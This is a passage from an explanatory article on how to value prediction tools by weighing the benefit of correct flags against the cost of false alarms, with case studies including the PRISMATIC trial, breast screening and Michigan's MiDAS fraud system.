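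Dividing by the NNT here is the same as multiplying by *e*, which would be 1/18, or 5.6%. For the illustrative tool, the rule gives a limit of $20,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 = $1,200 per flag. Acting on a flag costs $600 on average. That leaves $600 per flag, which over 600 flags gives the $360,000.

The rule works only with an unusual kind of NNT. Wyatt and colleagues define it as the number of people who need the intervention, but the 18 people in their example are those "who would otherwise have been admitted". The usual NNT counts everyone treated, including people who would have been fine without treatment. For example, *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* uses an NNT of 217 for statins, meaning that 217 people have to take them to prevent one non-fatal heart attack, though most of them would not have had one anyway.

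The NNT in the general practice, counted in the usual way, is 100 / 2 = 50. This already reflects that only 36% of the patients would otherwise have been admitted, so the correct limit is £2,000 / 50 = £40. Putting 50 into the rule counts the risk twice and gives £14.40. A practice that made this mistake would reject a £30 intervention that saves £10 per patient. If the 18 had been a usual NNT from a trial in equally high-risk patients, treating 100 people would prevent 5.6 admissions and the limit would be £111.

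The mistake is easy to make because Wyatt and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers the NNTs of comparable interventions, and published NNTs are normally of the usual kind. They also note that the NNT tends to be lower in high-risk populations, which is true of the usual figure and is why it should not be multiplied by precision. An earlier version of the proposal, in *Is risk stratification likely to improve the use of NHS resources?* (Wyatt, Mohammed and colleagues, 2021), also specified that the intervention had "no downside risk". The 2024 version omits this condition, but the arithmetic still depends on it.

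The number needed to benefit combines the same two quantities into the number of flags it takes to avert one loss. It is the number of flags needed to reach one real case, multiplied by the number of real cases that must be treated to avert one loss. In the general practice, that is 2.8 × 18, or about 50 flags. For the illustrative tool, it is 5 × 3.3, or about 17. Acting on 17 flags costs about $10,000 and averts a loss of $20,000. The measure is easy to explain to the staff who will act on the flags, because it is the number of people they will contact for each one they help.

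Leaving out the treatment effect makes the workload look much lighter than it is. *Predicting scheduled hospital attendance with artificial intelligence* defines the "number needed to call" as the phone calls required to prevent one missed appointment, but calculates it as one divided by precision, which assumes that every call to a would-be absentee works. Only about one in three does, so at a precision of 50%, staff would need about six calls to prevent one absence, not two.

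### Detection without benefit

All of these formulas give a positive *b* if *e* is large enough, but for several widely used tools nobody has shown that *e* is above zero. The most direct test was PRISMATIC, a randomised trial in South Wales reported in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018). It tested PRISM, a tool that used 37 variables to estimate each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the following year. Practices also received two hours of training and support from two local doctors, but the researchers did not specify how to use the scores.

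The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every practice starts without the tool and receives it at a randomly chosen time. This lets researchers compare practices that have the tool with practices still waiting for it, and separate its effect from general trends. The researchers invited 77 practices, and 32 took part, with 230,099 patients.

PRISM ranked patients reasonably well. When one patient later had an emergency admission and another did not, it gave the first a higher score about 75% of the time. Emergency admissions still rose, by 1% according to Snooks and colleagues, although their adjusted difference of 0.005 admissions per patient per year, on a base of 0.16, is closer to 3%. Health-care costs rose by £76 per patient per year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106). The tool cost £0.11 per patient in its first year, so getting it for free would have made almost no difference.

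Snooks and colleagues suggest that the scores and the payments for reviewing high-risk patients made doctors more aware of unmet needs and more willing to send patients to hospital. The practices had few new ways to help these patients. A plan to give practices more access to community teams was not carried out, and staff logged in to PRISM only about eight times per practice, mostly to print lists for the payment scheme. NIHR's *Introducing a primary care risk prediction tool did not reduce emergency admissions*, a commentary from the trial's funder, adds that existing services may limit how far anyone can manage complex illness outside hospital.

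The evidence that PRISM failed to save money is stronger than the evidence that its flags did harm. Costs rose by £61 per patient among the 80% of patients with the lowest scores, and this group accounts for about three-fifths of the total increase. Flags are unlikely to explain that rise, because the tool did not single out these patients. Perhaps doctors became more cautious with everyone, or something else changed at the same time. Among the 5% with the highest scores, adjusted admissions fell slightly before a logarithmic transformation but rose after it, because the transformation gives less weight to the heaviest users of hospitals. The cost estimates for these patients are too imprecise to show whether costs rose or fell.

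More care may benefit patients. They reported better physical health after PRISM was introduced, though they were slightly less satisfied and an overall measure of quality of life did not improve. An estimate that counts only admissions would miss any gain in health. The researchers put the probability that PRISM was cost-effective at 46% if the health service pays £20,000 for a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health.

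A follow-up study, PRISMATIC 2, was designed to use data from more than 200 local health commissioners and interviews at 16 practices to test whether admissions also rose across England. PRIME Centre Wales' *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* gives the project's end date as July 2025 but lists its outputs as still to follow.

Other studies of similar tools are not much more encouraging. *Promising algorithms to perilous applications* (Oddy, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 51 studies of 28 models that predict primary-care patients' use of health care. Most real-world evaluations reported no change or an increase in the use of care among the targeted patients, and only a third showed some benefit. The problem may be the help that patients get after they are flagged. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* cites a review of 36 studies in which case management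 for vulnerable patients made no significant difference to total costs, deaths or the use of care. If a flag leads only to help that makes no difference, a better model will not make *b* positive.

These results also cast doubt on a common way of choosing *e*. Liley and colleagues' assumption that 20% of emergency admissions in Scotland are avoidable matches an estimate that Snooks and colleagues quote in their introduction. But an admission is "avoidable" if some form of care could have prevented it, perhaps years earlier, even if a doctor with a list of names could not prevent it this year. The 20% is better treated as an upper limit unless a trial of the specific intervention supports it. A doctor interviewed for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* wanted new tools to come with a package of effective interventions that staff know how to deliver. Estimating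 *b* also requires a specific intervention, because *e* can't be looked up without one.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated middle-school students' chances of finishing high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated it with data on more than 200,000 students. The predictions were good. Of the students it rated low-risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk.

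Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of a flag by comparing students who scored just above and just below the high-risk threshold, who were nearly alike except for the label. A high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. In the high-risk group, 30% failed to graduate on time. If the estimated effect is in percentage points and applies to the whole group, 35% would have failed to do so without the label. That makes *e* about 14%, with a range from slightly below zero to 29%. The comparison only covers students close to the threshold, and those at the highest risk may respond differently.

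Randomised trials of other school warning systems found little benefit. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but grades and suspensions had not changed. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

The Wisconsin estimate is hard to attribute to any particular intervention. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without prescriptive guidance on how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Some schools may have had effective programmes and others none.

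Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the individual scores added anything. A model that used only school and district data, such as size, budget and demographics, could pick out a group of students at least as suitable for help, because dropouts are so concentrated in certain places. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They assume that help works equally well for any student who is not very likely to graduate. Individual records would matter more for a programme that only helps students with poor attendance. They also caution against applying the result to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

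### High risk and high benefit

A risk model ranks people by how likely they are to suffer a loss, but *b* depends on how much of that loss the intervention can prevent. For example, someone with advanced heart failure may have a very high risk of hospital admission that a phone call won't reduce.

Suppose that the 120 true positives in the illustrative example consist of 60 people in whom the intervention averts half of the losses and 60 in whom it averts a tenth. The average *e* is still 0.30. If the false alarms split evenly between the two groups, the responsive group brings a net benefit of 60 × $9,000 − 240 × $500 = $420,000. The other group brings a net loss of $60,000, because each detection is worth only $1,000. Not flagging that group would raise the total net benefit from $360,000 to $420,000, even though recall would fall to 30% and precision would stay at 20%.

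Health services call models that identify responsive people "impactibility models". One way to build them is to predict how much an intervention changes each person's risk. This requires data on similar people with and without the intervention, preferably from a randomised trial, because nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person. An ordinary risk model only needs records of who had the event. Wyatt and colleagues point out that their cost rule also applies to impactibility models. A more responsive group has a lower NNT, but precision may also be lower, and the intervention pays for itself only if the combination of the two is favourable.

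Overdiagnosis is the extreme case of a correct flag without a benefit. In cancer screening, it means diagnosing a cancer that would never have come to light in the patient's lifetime without screening. The tumour is real, so it counts as a true positive and raises both recall and precision. But detecting it averts no loss, and the patient may have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. If 30 of the 120 illustrative detections were overdiagnosed and *e* was 0.30 for the other 90, the net benefit would be 90 × $5,000 − 30 × $1,000 − $240,000 = $180,000. Overdiagnosis of a quarter of the detected cases would therefore halve the net benefit, before counting any harm from the treatment.

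The rate of overdiagnosis depends partly on what developers train the model to predict. In *An Economic Approach to Machine Learning in Health Policy*, Daysal, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) used Danish health records to train one model to predict which women's mammograms would lead to the discovery of an invasive tumour, and another to predict which would look abnormal. An abnormal mammogram may seem the more natural target because it is the direct result of screening. The models predicted their own targets about equally well. The tumour model ranked a random case above a random non-case 62.9% of the time, and the abnormal-mammogram model did so 62.5% of the time.

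Daysal and colleagues then used the rollout of screening across most of Denmark between 2007 and 2010 to estimate the effect of early detection on the women each model put in the riskier half. Screening ought to find tumours while they are small, so that fewer grow large. If the number of small tumours detected rises by much more than the number of large ones falls, many of the additional small ones would probably never have grown.

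| Women in the riskier half, according to | Rise in small tumours per 100,000 women per year | Fall in large tumours per 100,000 women per year | Estimated overdiagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive-tumour model | 117 | 79 | 32% |
| Abnormal-mammogram model | 137 | 54 | 61% |

The abnormal-mammogram model led to more diagnoses and less benefit, probably because it also picked out women prone to false positives and slow-growing tumours. Daysal and colleagues report that large tumours fell by 31% among women whom the invasive-tumour model rated high-risk and by 16% among those whom the abnormal-mammogram model rated high-risk. However, these percentages count only the reduction beyond that among low-risk women. Their regression results imply total reductions of 40% and 34%, so the choice of target affected overdiagnosis more than the relative fall in large tumours.

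The estimates assume that the number of tumours would have stayed the same without the screening programme. Estimates of overdiagnosis also vary between methods, and Daysal and colleagues cite rates from 14% to 81% in earlier studies. An analyst putting a value on a detected cancer should therefore try several overdiagnosis rates. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either rate, because both rates come from the same women and the same method.

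### Borrowing a treatment effect

Few organisations can run a trial before they buy a tool, so *e* usually comes from a trial in a different population. The relative risk reduction is normally the safest figure to use, because the absolute reduction and the NNT both depend on the trial participants' baseline risk.

Suppose that, in a trial of the illustrative intervention, 10% of untreated participants and 7% of treated participants suffered the loss. The absolute reduction is 3 percentage points, the NNT is 33 and the relative reduction is 30%. People flagged by the illustrative tool have a 20% risk, twice that of the untreated participants in the trial. If the relative reduction is the same for them, their risk falls by 6 percentage points, and acting on 600 flags averts 36 losses. Using the trial's NNT directly would give 600 / 33, or 18 losses averted. Using the same NNT in Wyatt and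 colleagues' rule would further multiply the 18 by 20%, giving only 3.6.

*Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* gives a formula that suits this situation. Net benefit is the decrease in the event rate minus the share of people treated multiplied by the ratio of treatment harm to event harm. In the illustrative example, treatment costs $600 on average and an event costs $20,000, so the ratio is 0.03. Subtracting 600 treatments × 0.03 from the 36 averted losses leaves the equivalent of 18 losses, which at $20,000 each is $360,000 again. Treating high-risk people tends to produce more net benefit because the number of events averted increases with risk, while the cost and side effects of treatment stay roughly the same for each person.

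A constant relative reduction is still an assumption. People who join a trial have agreed to take part, and many have already asked for help, whereas people flagged by a model may feel well and not want any. An effect measured among everyone offered treatment in the trial, including those who refused or dropped out, is better than one measured only among those who completed it, but it still needs adjusting if uptake will be lower after a flag. The adjustment should cover only the difference in uptake, since the trial's result already includes its own refusals. If the trial compared the intervention with no care and the flagged patients already see a doctor regularly, they already get part of the measured benefit.

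Where a trial reports results for subgroups, an analyst can reweight them to match the flagged population. If the relative reduction was 40% in people under 65 and 20% in older people, and 80% of the flagged cases are older, *e* is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.24. The illustrative net benefit would be $216,000. Subgroup results are noisier than the overall result because they come from fewer people, so it makes sense to calculate the estimate with and without reweighting. Reweighting also cannot correct for traits the trial did not record, such as how willing people were to change their habits.

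If there is no comparable trial, people tend to assume a round number. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* uses a relative reduction of 20% and warns readers not to interpret the results as causal effects. It can be more informative to work backwards and find the *e* at which the tool's net benefit falls to zero, which is 0.15 for the illustrative tool. Someone who knows the intervention can then look for evidence that it has ever averted 15% of losses in people who did not ask for it.

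## What a false alarm costs

The cost per false alarm, *c*, is the total loss to everyone affected when a tool flags a non-case. The illustrative tool raises 480 false alarms at $500 each. Its 120 true positives are worth $600,000, so the net benefit reaches zero when *c* rises to $600,000 / 480 = $1,250. An analyst who counted only the follow-up test could easily miss another $750 in losses per false alarm.

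Several kinds of loss can belong in *c*, though few tools cause all of them.

| Part of *c* | How to measure it | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up tests | Insurance claims or hospital records, compared with those of similar unflagged people | Insurer or health service, sometimes the patient |
| Staff time | Timed observation, multiplied by wages | Organisation using the tool |
| The flagged person's time | Surveys of hours and travel | Person flagged |
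| Anxiety | Questionnaires before and after the result, converted into QALYs | Person flagged |
| Side effects of needless treatment | Complication rates from trials or registries | Person flagged, and whoever pays for their care |
| Stigma | Later jobs, credit and use of services, compared with similar unflagged people | Person flagged |
| Wrongful sanction | Agency and court records of penalties and seizures | Person flagged |
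| Appeals and redress | Staff hours, legal fees and damages | Both sides |

Some of these losses overlap. If an agency wrongly takes $1,000 from someone and later returns it, the person has gone without the money for a while and spent effort appealing, but the $1,000 itself cancels out.

### False alarms that a second check clears

A false alarm costs much less if someone discovers the mistake before acting on it. In the illustrative example, suppose that checking a non-case costs $300 and the check clears nine out of ten. The tenth person gets an unnecessary treatment that costs $2,000, including its side effects. The average cost of a false alarm, *c*, is then $300 + 0.10 × $2,000 = $500. If the check cleared only half of the non-cases, or if each unnecessary treatment did $10,000 of harm, *c* would be $1,300 and the tool would lose money. Estimating separately the false alarms that are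 caught and those that lead to treatment is therefore useful, even if only the average goes into the formula.

*When Fever Hides Fire*, a review of methods for recognising sepsis in children, describes a study by Gomes and colleagues in which adding a clinician's evaluation to electronic screening raised precision from 2.94% to 42.0%. False alarms per correct flag fell from 33 to 1.4. The clinicians' time still belongs in *c*, because they had to examine children who turned out not to have sepsis.

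Recall also rose slightly in that study, from 86.7% to 90.0%. Checking only flagged patients cannot raise recall, so the clinicians presumably found some cases the software had missed. More often, a check will wrongly clear a few real cases. If it cleared 12 of the 120 in the illustrative example, the loss would be at least $60,000.

### The measured cost of false-positive mammograms

Breast screening has some of the best data on false alarms. In England, about 4% of screened women have to come back for further tests, and about 77% of those do not have cancer, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false-positive screening test results*. This amounts to about 65,000 false positives a year.

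For the United States, the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an estimate of $2.8 billion a year for false-positive mammograms. To use this total for *c*, an analyst must divide it by the number of false alarms. An Ontario study, *Healthcare and Cancer Treatment Costs of Breast Screening Outcomes*, has a more suitable design. It covers women aged 50 to 74 whom the province screened between 2011 and 2014, and adds up the health-care costs of 46,081 women in the year after a false positive. Some of these costs would have arisen anyway, so an analyst must subtract the costs of similar women after a clear mammogram. The study's "net" costs are instead the difference between the costs of women advised to attend every year and those of women advised to attend every two years.

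The estimated net benefit can depend heavily on which spending the analyst attributes to the test. *Downstream Mammary and Extramammary Cascade Services and Spending* used US insurance claims to compare the six months after a breast MRI scan with the six months after a mammogram. Spending on follow-up services was $606 higher per woman after MRI, mostly for breast care, but spending on all services was $1,404 higher. The larger figure may include care unrelated to the scan. Neither figure is an estimate of *c*, because both are averages over everyone scanned and include the follow-up of real cancers. In the illustrative example, though, setting *c* to $606 would give a net benefit of about $309,000, while setting it to $1,404 would give a loss of about $74,000.

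Anxiety is harder to value. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a systematic review for a Canadian task force, used a scale on which 1 is full health and healthy women eligible for screening average 0.94. A positive mammogram probably lowers a woman's score by 0.07 while she waits for tests, and the score may still be 0.03 to 0.04 lower after tests rule out cancer. The total loss depends more on how long the anxiety lasts than on how bad it is at first. A drop of 0.07 during a two-week wait amounts to about 0.0027 QALYs, or one day of full health, while a drop of 0.035 that lasts a year amounts to 13 times as much.

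Researchers disagree about how long the distress lasts. *Patient-reported outcomes associated with cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that anxiety rose for two weeks to a month and that false positives had no long-term psychological effects. The English paper on false positives cites other reviews in which worry about breast cancer was sometimes still present three years later. *The half-painted picture* calls the evidence mixed and includes a lung study of 2,812 participants in which false positives made no significant difference to anxiety or quality of life at one or six months. These results may be compatible, since a woman can worry about breast cancer for years without scoring higher on a general anxiety questionnaire.

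Modellers consequently choose very different values:

- *Cost-effectiveness of organised versus opportunistic mammography breast cancer screening in low-resourced country*, a model for Jordan, assumes that screening has no effect on quality of life.
- *Quality-adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, which uses Norwegian data, takes off 0.025 for the first month and 0.0125 for the next three years. This adds up to about 0.04 QALYs, and 95% of it comes after the first month.
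- *Cost-Effectiveness of AI for Risk-Stratified Breast Cancer Screening*, a British model, uses a loss of 0.0771 QALYs.

At £20,000 per QALY, a false positive costs nothing in the first model, about £790 in the second and about £1,540 in the third. For England's 65,000 false positives, the total ranges from zero to £100 million a year. Zero is hard to defend, since even the more reassuring reviews found some anxiety in the first weeks. The two higher values depend on effects that last much longer, so an analyst should at least show the result for both a short and a long duration.

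### Flags that staff stop reading

A fixed price per false alarm doesn't account for staff who see many false alarms and start to ignore flags, including correct ones. If they ignored a quarter of the flags in the example at random, they would act on 90 true and 360 false positives. Recall in practice would fall from 60% to 45% and the net benefit from $360,000 to $270,000, even if ignoring a flag took no time.

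Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, studied an alert that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. They used records of 55,649 office visits to 418 doctors over 41 months at a large academic health system in California. A doctor counted as responding if she selected any option in the alert. Murad and colleagues compared responses by how many alerts of any kind, except medication alerts, the doctor had seen in the previous 90 days.

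| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Odds of responding, relative to the first group |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 1 |
| 125 to 333 | 1.12 |
| 334 to 720 | 0.71 |
| More than 720 | 0.38 |

If half of the doctors in the first group responded, odds of 0.38 would mean that about 28% of the last group did. The relationship is far from linear. An extra hundred alerts seem to do no harm to a doctor who sees few, but may do a lot of harm to one who already sees several hundred, so the same false alarm can do more harm in one clinic than in another.

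This was not an experiment, so responses might have fallen because the alert was no longer new. The timing makes that less likely. The response rate stayed between 50% and 60% from September 2017 to January 2019, and declined gradually after the average number of competing alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 in June 2019. The results were also similar when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between doctors. But the response rate only measures how often doctors selected an option, and the study did not measure whether patients got better care.

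Since the doctors were reacting to the total number of alerts, a new tool can also make them less responsive to alerts from older systems. That loss should be counted in the new tool's *c*, but it will show up in the results of the other systems, where nobody is likely to look for it.

The evidence from hospital wards covers more settings but is less precise. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, found 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Some staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a deteriorating patient, and some switched them off. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a hospital study of medication alerts, found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure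 for all alerts may be higher.

When so few alerts are relevant, ignoring one is usually the right decision. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* quotes an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014 and were wrong to do so in about 5.5 million cases, which led to roughly 196,600 adverse drug events. A high dismissal rate is therefore poor evidence of fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue measurably. They recommend looking for a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, so a hospital has to start measuring before it switches on a new tool.

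Removing useless alerts may not reverse alert fatigue. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* combined a survey, in which 55% of doctors admitted dismissing alerts unread, with an analysis of prescriptions before and after the removal of about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month. Prescribing did not change significantly. The alerts had evidently done little good, so removing them saved time without obvious harm, but doctors showed no sign of paying more attention to those that remained.

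Handler, Feied and Gillam (2022) point out in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* that even a correct alarm may only interrupt staff if an earlier one has already alerted them to the same event. They propose "snoozing", which suppresses further alarms for a set time after the first and can often raise precision without lowering recall. They also recommend scoring each alarm by how useful it is at that moment, instead of giving every correct alarm the same value and every false one the same penalty.

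### Repeated screening

False alarms accumulate when a programme screens the same people repeatedly. At a false-positive rate of 4.9%, a non-case has a 95.1% chance of avoiding a flag in one round. If the rounds are independent, the chance of avoiding a flag in all ten rounds is 0.951<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so the tool flags about 40% of non-cases at least once.

In practice, the rounds are not independent, because the traits that cause a false alarm one year are often still there the next. The illustrative tool would raise about 4,800 false alarms over ten rounds whether or not the rounds were independent. If they were, the false alarms would affect about 3,900 people, most of them once. At the other extreme, the same 480 people would get ten each. Repeat false alarms could take little time to resolve if staff keep a record of whom they have cleared, but they could be the most harmful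 kind if each one leads to another biopsy.

Later rounds bring less benefit than the first, because the first finds cases that have built up over years and later ones find mostly new cases. If the illustrative base rate fell to 1% in the second round and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the tool would find 60 cases and raise about 485 false alarms. The net benefit would be about $58,000, less than a sixth of the first round's $360,000, so multiplying the first-round figure by ten would greatly overstate the value of a ten-year programme.

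### When a flag leads to a penalty

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud. The software used fixed rules instead of machine learning, but it illustrates how much *c* depends on what happens after a flag. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described two stages that are worth considering separately.

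MiDAS first compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people claimed, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records disagreed. Many of these flags were wrong because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency averaged them over every week in it. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have done both at once. This averaging accounted for 72% of 6,872 reversed findings, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

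The second stage was the decision to penalise. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper, and the rules treated silence as deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers were also treated as fraud, even from people who stated that any false information was unintentional. The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and collected the money from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered a questionnaire posted to her online account, was billed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If a mismatch had led only to a phone call, even a very inaccurate matching stage would have done fairly little harm.

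The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed and published the final counts in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

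The more widely known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had examined 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

If we count each upheld finding as correct, precision was 15% for the computer alone and 56% with an investigator. These figures are rough because the agency reversed findings based on quarterly wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so some reversals may have cleared people who had committed fraud. Most reversals involved people who had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS's precision in detecting overpayments was therefore much higher than these figures, but the agency used it to impose penalties for fraud.

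The investigators may have helped, but their cases could also have been different from the start. Staff who decided cases applied the same rules as the software, including the rule about silence. This probably explains why so many of their findings were wrong too. A human check reduces *c* only if the person can reach a different conclusion.

Compensation came slowly. The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested in time. It took his tax refund the following June and admitted in September that he had done nothing wrong, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency's 2017 review led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of another $20 million for economic losses and hardship.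 About 3,200 people had joined the lawsuit, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), so the average share was about $6,250 before any legal fees.

Those payments don't capture the total harm. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) lists foreclosures, bankruptcies and credit checks that people were still failing years later. An article in the Wisconsin Law Review describes others who never received the agency's letter, missed the 30-day deadline for an appeal and still had to pay. Yet even if 12% of the false alarms in the illustrative example each led to an extra loss of only $6,250, *c* would reach $1,250 and eliminate the net benefit.

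### Who pays

The organisation that buys a tool often receives the savings, while the people the tool wrongly flags bear much of the cost. Suppose an agency receives the whole $5,000 benefit of each detection. It pays $200 of the cost of each false alarm, and the person flagged loses the other $300 in time and worry. Now suppose the agency also wrongly collects a $1,000 penalty from each person flagged in error and keeps the money.

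| Illustrative example | Agency | Non-cases flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $504,000 | −$144,000 | $360,000 |
| Wrongful penalty of $1,000 | $984,000 | −$624,000 | $360,000 |

The total is the same in both rows because the penalty only moves money from the people flagged to the agency. In the agency's own accounts, each false alarm now brings in $800, so the tool looks better the more innocent people it flags. The report needs both columns because the agency's result leaves out the harm to the people flagged, and the total doesn't show the transfer.

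Health economists state whose costs they count, which they call the perspective. *Implementing a Risk-Stratified National Breast Screening Programme in the United Kingdom* takes the perspective of the National Health Service and includes the cost of recalls and biopsies after false positives. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* also counts only health-system costs. In its model, replacing one of two radiologists with AI reduces the cost of a scan from 110 to 97.50 Singapore dollars. An analysis from this perspective includes that saving in full but leaves out the pay a woman loses when she takes a day off work for a needless biopsy. It can still account for her anxiety by including it in QALYs.

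Shifting costs to patients can also reduce the benefit of detection. Hughes, Espinoza and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Cost-Sharing and Utilization of Breast Cancer Diagnostic Imaging*, studied 230,845 insured American women who had a mammogram in 2016. Those whose insurance left them with higher out-of-pocket costs had significantly fewer follow-up tests. Some of the women who skip a test will have cancer, so charging patients more to save the insurer money on false alarms may also lower *e*.

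The harms of false alarms can also be uneven among the people screened. In the British model of AI in breast screening, mammography finds 62% of cancers in dense breasts and 90% in breasts that are not dense, with false-positive rates of 2.9% and 1.5% respectively. Women with dense breasts therefore get less of the benefit and nearly twice as many false alarms. If screening rounds are independent, about 25% of these women would have at least one false positive in ten rounds, compared with 14% of other women.

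A screening tool can have a positive net benefit overall and still do more harm than good to one group. Suppose the illustrative population consists of two groups of equal size with 60 true positives each, but the first group has 120 false alarms and the second has 360. If a false alarm costs $500 in the first group and $1,000 in the second, perhaps because fewer people there have paid sick leave, the first group gains $240,000 and the second loses $60,000. The overall net benefit is still $180,000. Reporting the groups separately shows the loss, which gives the organisation a reason to pay for the second group's time off or to stop flagging people in it until the model improves.

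### Harms that savings may not offset

It is not obvious that a wrongful accusation of fraud should have a price. One argument for pricing it is that any agency that investigates fraud will sometimes accuse innocent people, and a spreadsheet with no entry for this harm counts it as zero. Even a rough price would have made MiDAS look much worse before its launch. Courts also weigh such interests against each other. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court described a three-part balancing test for due process, the right to fair treatment before the state takes someone's property. The court granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors, partly because the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs notices with a 30-day window to protest and took money from them only months or years later.

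The argument against putting a price on such harms is that enough small savings can then outweigh any of them. If a wrongful bankruptcy counts as $200,000, 40 extra detections in the illustrative example would justify it, and the person who went bankrupt would get none of the benefit. The Michigan Supreme Court took a similarly firm view of rights in Bauserman's case, holding that people could sue the state for damages because a right without a remedy is only "a voluntary obligation". The remedy was money, but this does not mean that an agency may skip a fair hearing if it budgets enough to pay the damages.

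An agency can combine the two views by limiting what may follow a flag and then pricing the harms that remain. Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Before MiDAS went into use, the state agency's own consultant had made a similar recommendation, that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. In the illustrative example, a review costing $200 per flag would reduce the net benefit by $120,000, to $240,000. An agency that regards the review as a duty would pay for it even if the tool then lost money, or would stop using the tool.

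Requiring someone to review each case may not be enough, given that the agency reversed 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator. A stronger limit would apply to the results. For example, an agency could have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of its penalties every month, and suspend all penalties if the reviewers overturned more than a fixed share of the sample.

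## Choosing the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off finds more cases but also raises more false alarms. Each step down the ranking usually finds fewer new cases than the one before. Suppose the illustrative tool could flag the 200, 600 or 1,200 people with the highest scores.

| People flagged (illustrative) | Real cases | Precision | Recall | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 35% | 35% | 0.35 | $285,000 |
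| 600 | 120 | 20% | 60% | 0.30 | $360,000 |
| 1,200 | 150 | 12.5% | 75% | 0.21 | $225,000 |

The loosest cut-off has a precision of 12.5%, above the break-even precision of 9.1%, so its net benefit is positive. But its net benefit is $135,000 lower than that of the cut-off that flags 600 people. Only 30 of the extra 600 people it flags (5%) are real cases. Detecting those 30 is worth $150,000, but the 570 false alarms cost $285,000.

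Going from 200 flags to 600 is worthwhile, even though precision falls from 35% to 20%. The extra 400 people include 50 cases, or 12.5%. Detecting those cases is worth $250,000, and the 350 false alarms cost $175,000. The net gain is $75,000, or $187.50 per extra flag.

The average flag at the loosest cut-off is also worth $187.50 ($225,000 / 1,200). Someone who saw only this average would not know that the lower-ranked half of the flags lose $225 each. Choosing a cut-off therefore requires looking at the people ranked close to it.

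### The threshold probability

The reasoning behind break-even precision also works for one person. If *p* is that person's risk of being a real case, flagging them makes no difference when *p* × *b* equals (1 − *p*) × *c*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold probability, the lowest individual risk at which flagging does more good than harm:

threshold probability = *c* / (*b* + *c*)

The threshold probability for the illustrative tool is again 9.1%. But break-even precision is the minimum average risk of everyone flagged, whereas the threshold probability is the minimum risk for each person flagged. Flagging someone is worth their risk minus the threshold, multiplied by (*b* + *c*). Here, that is a gain of $600 for a person with a risk of 20%, nothing at 9.1%, and a loss of $225 at 5%.

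Small errors in the cut-off reduce net benefit only slightly, because flagging someone whose risk is near the threshold has almost the same value as not flagging them. For example, flagging 100 people who each have an 8% risk would lose only about $6,000 in total.

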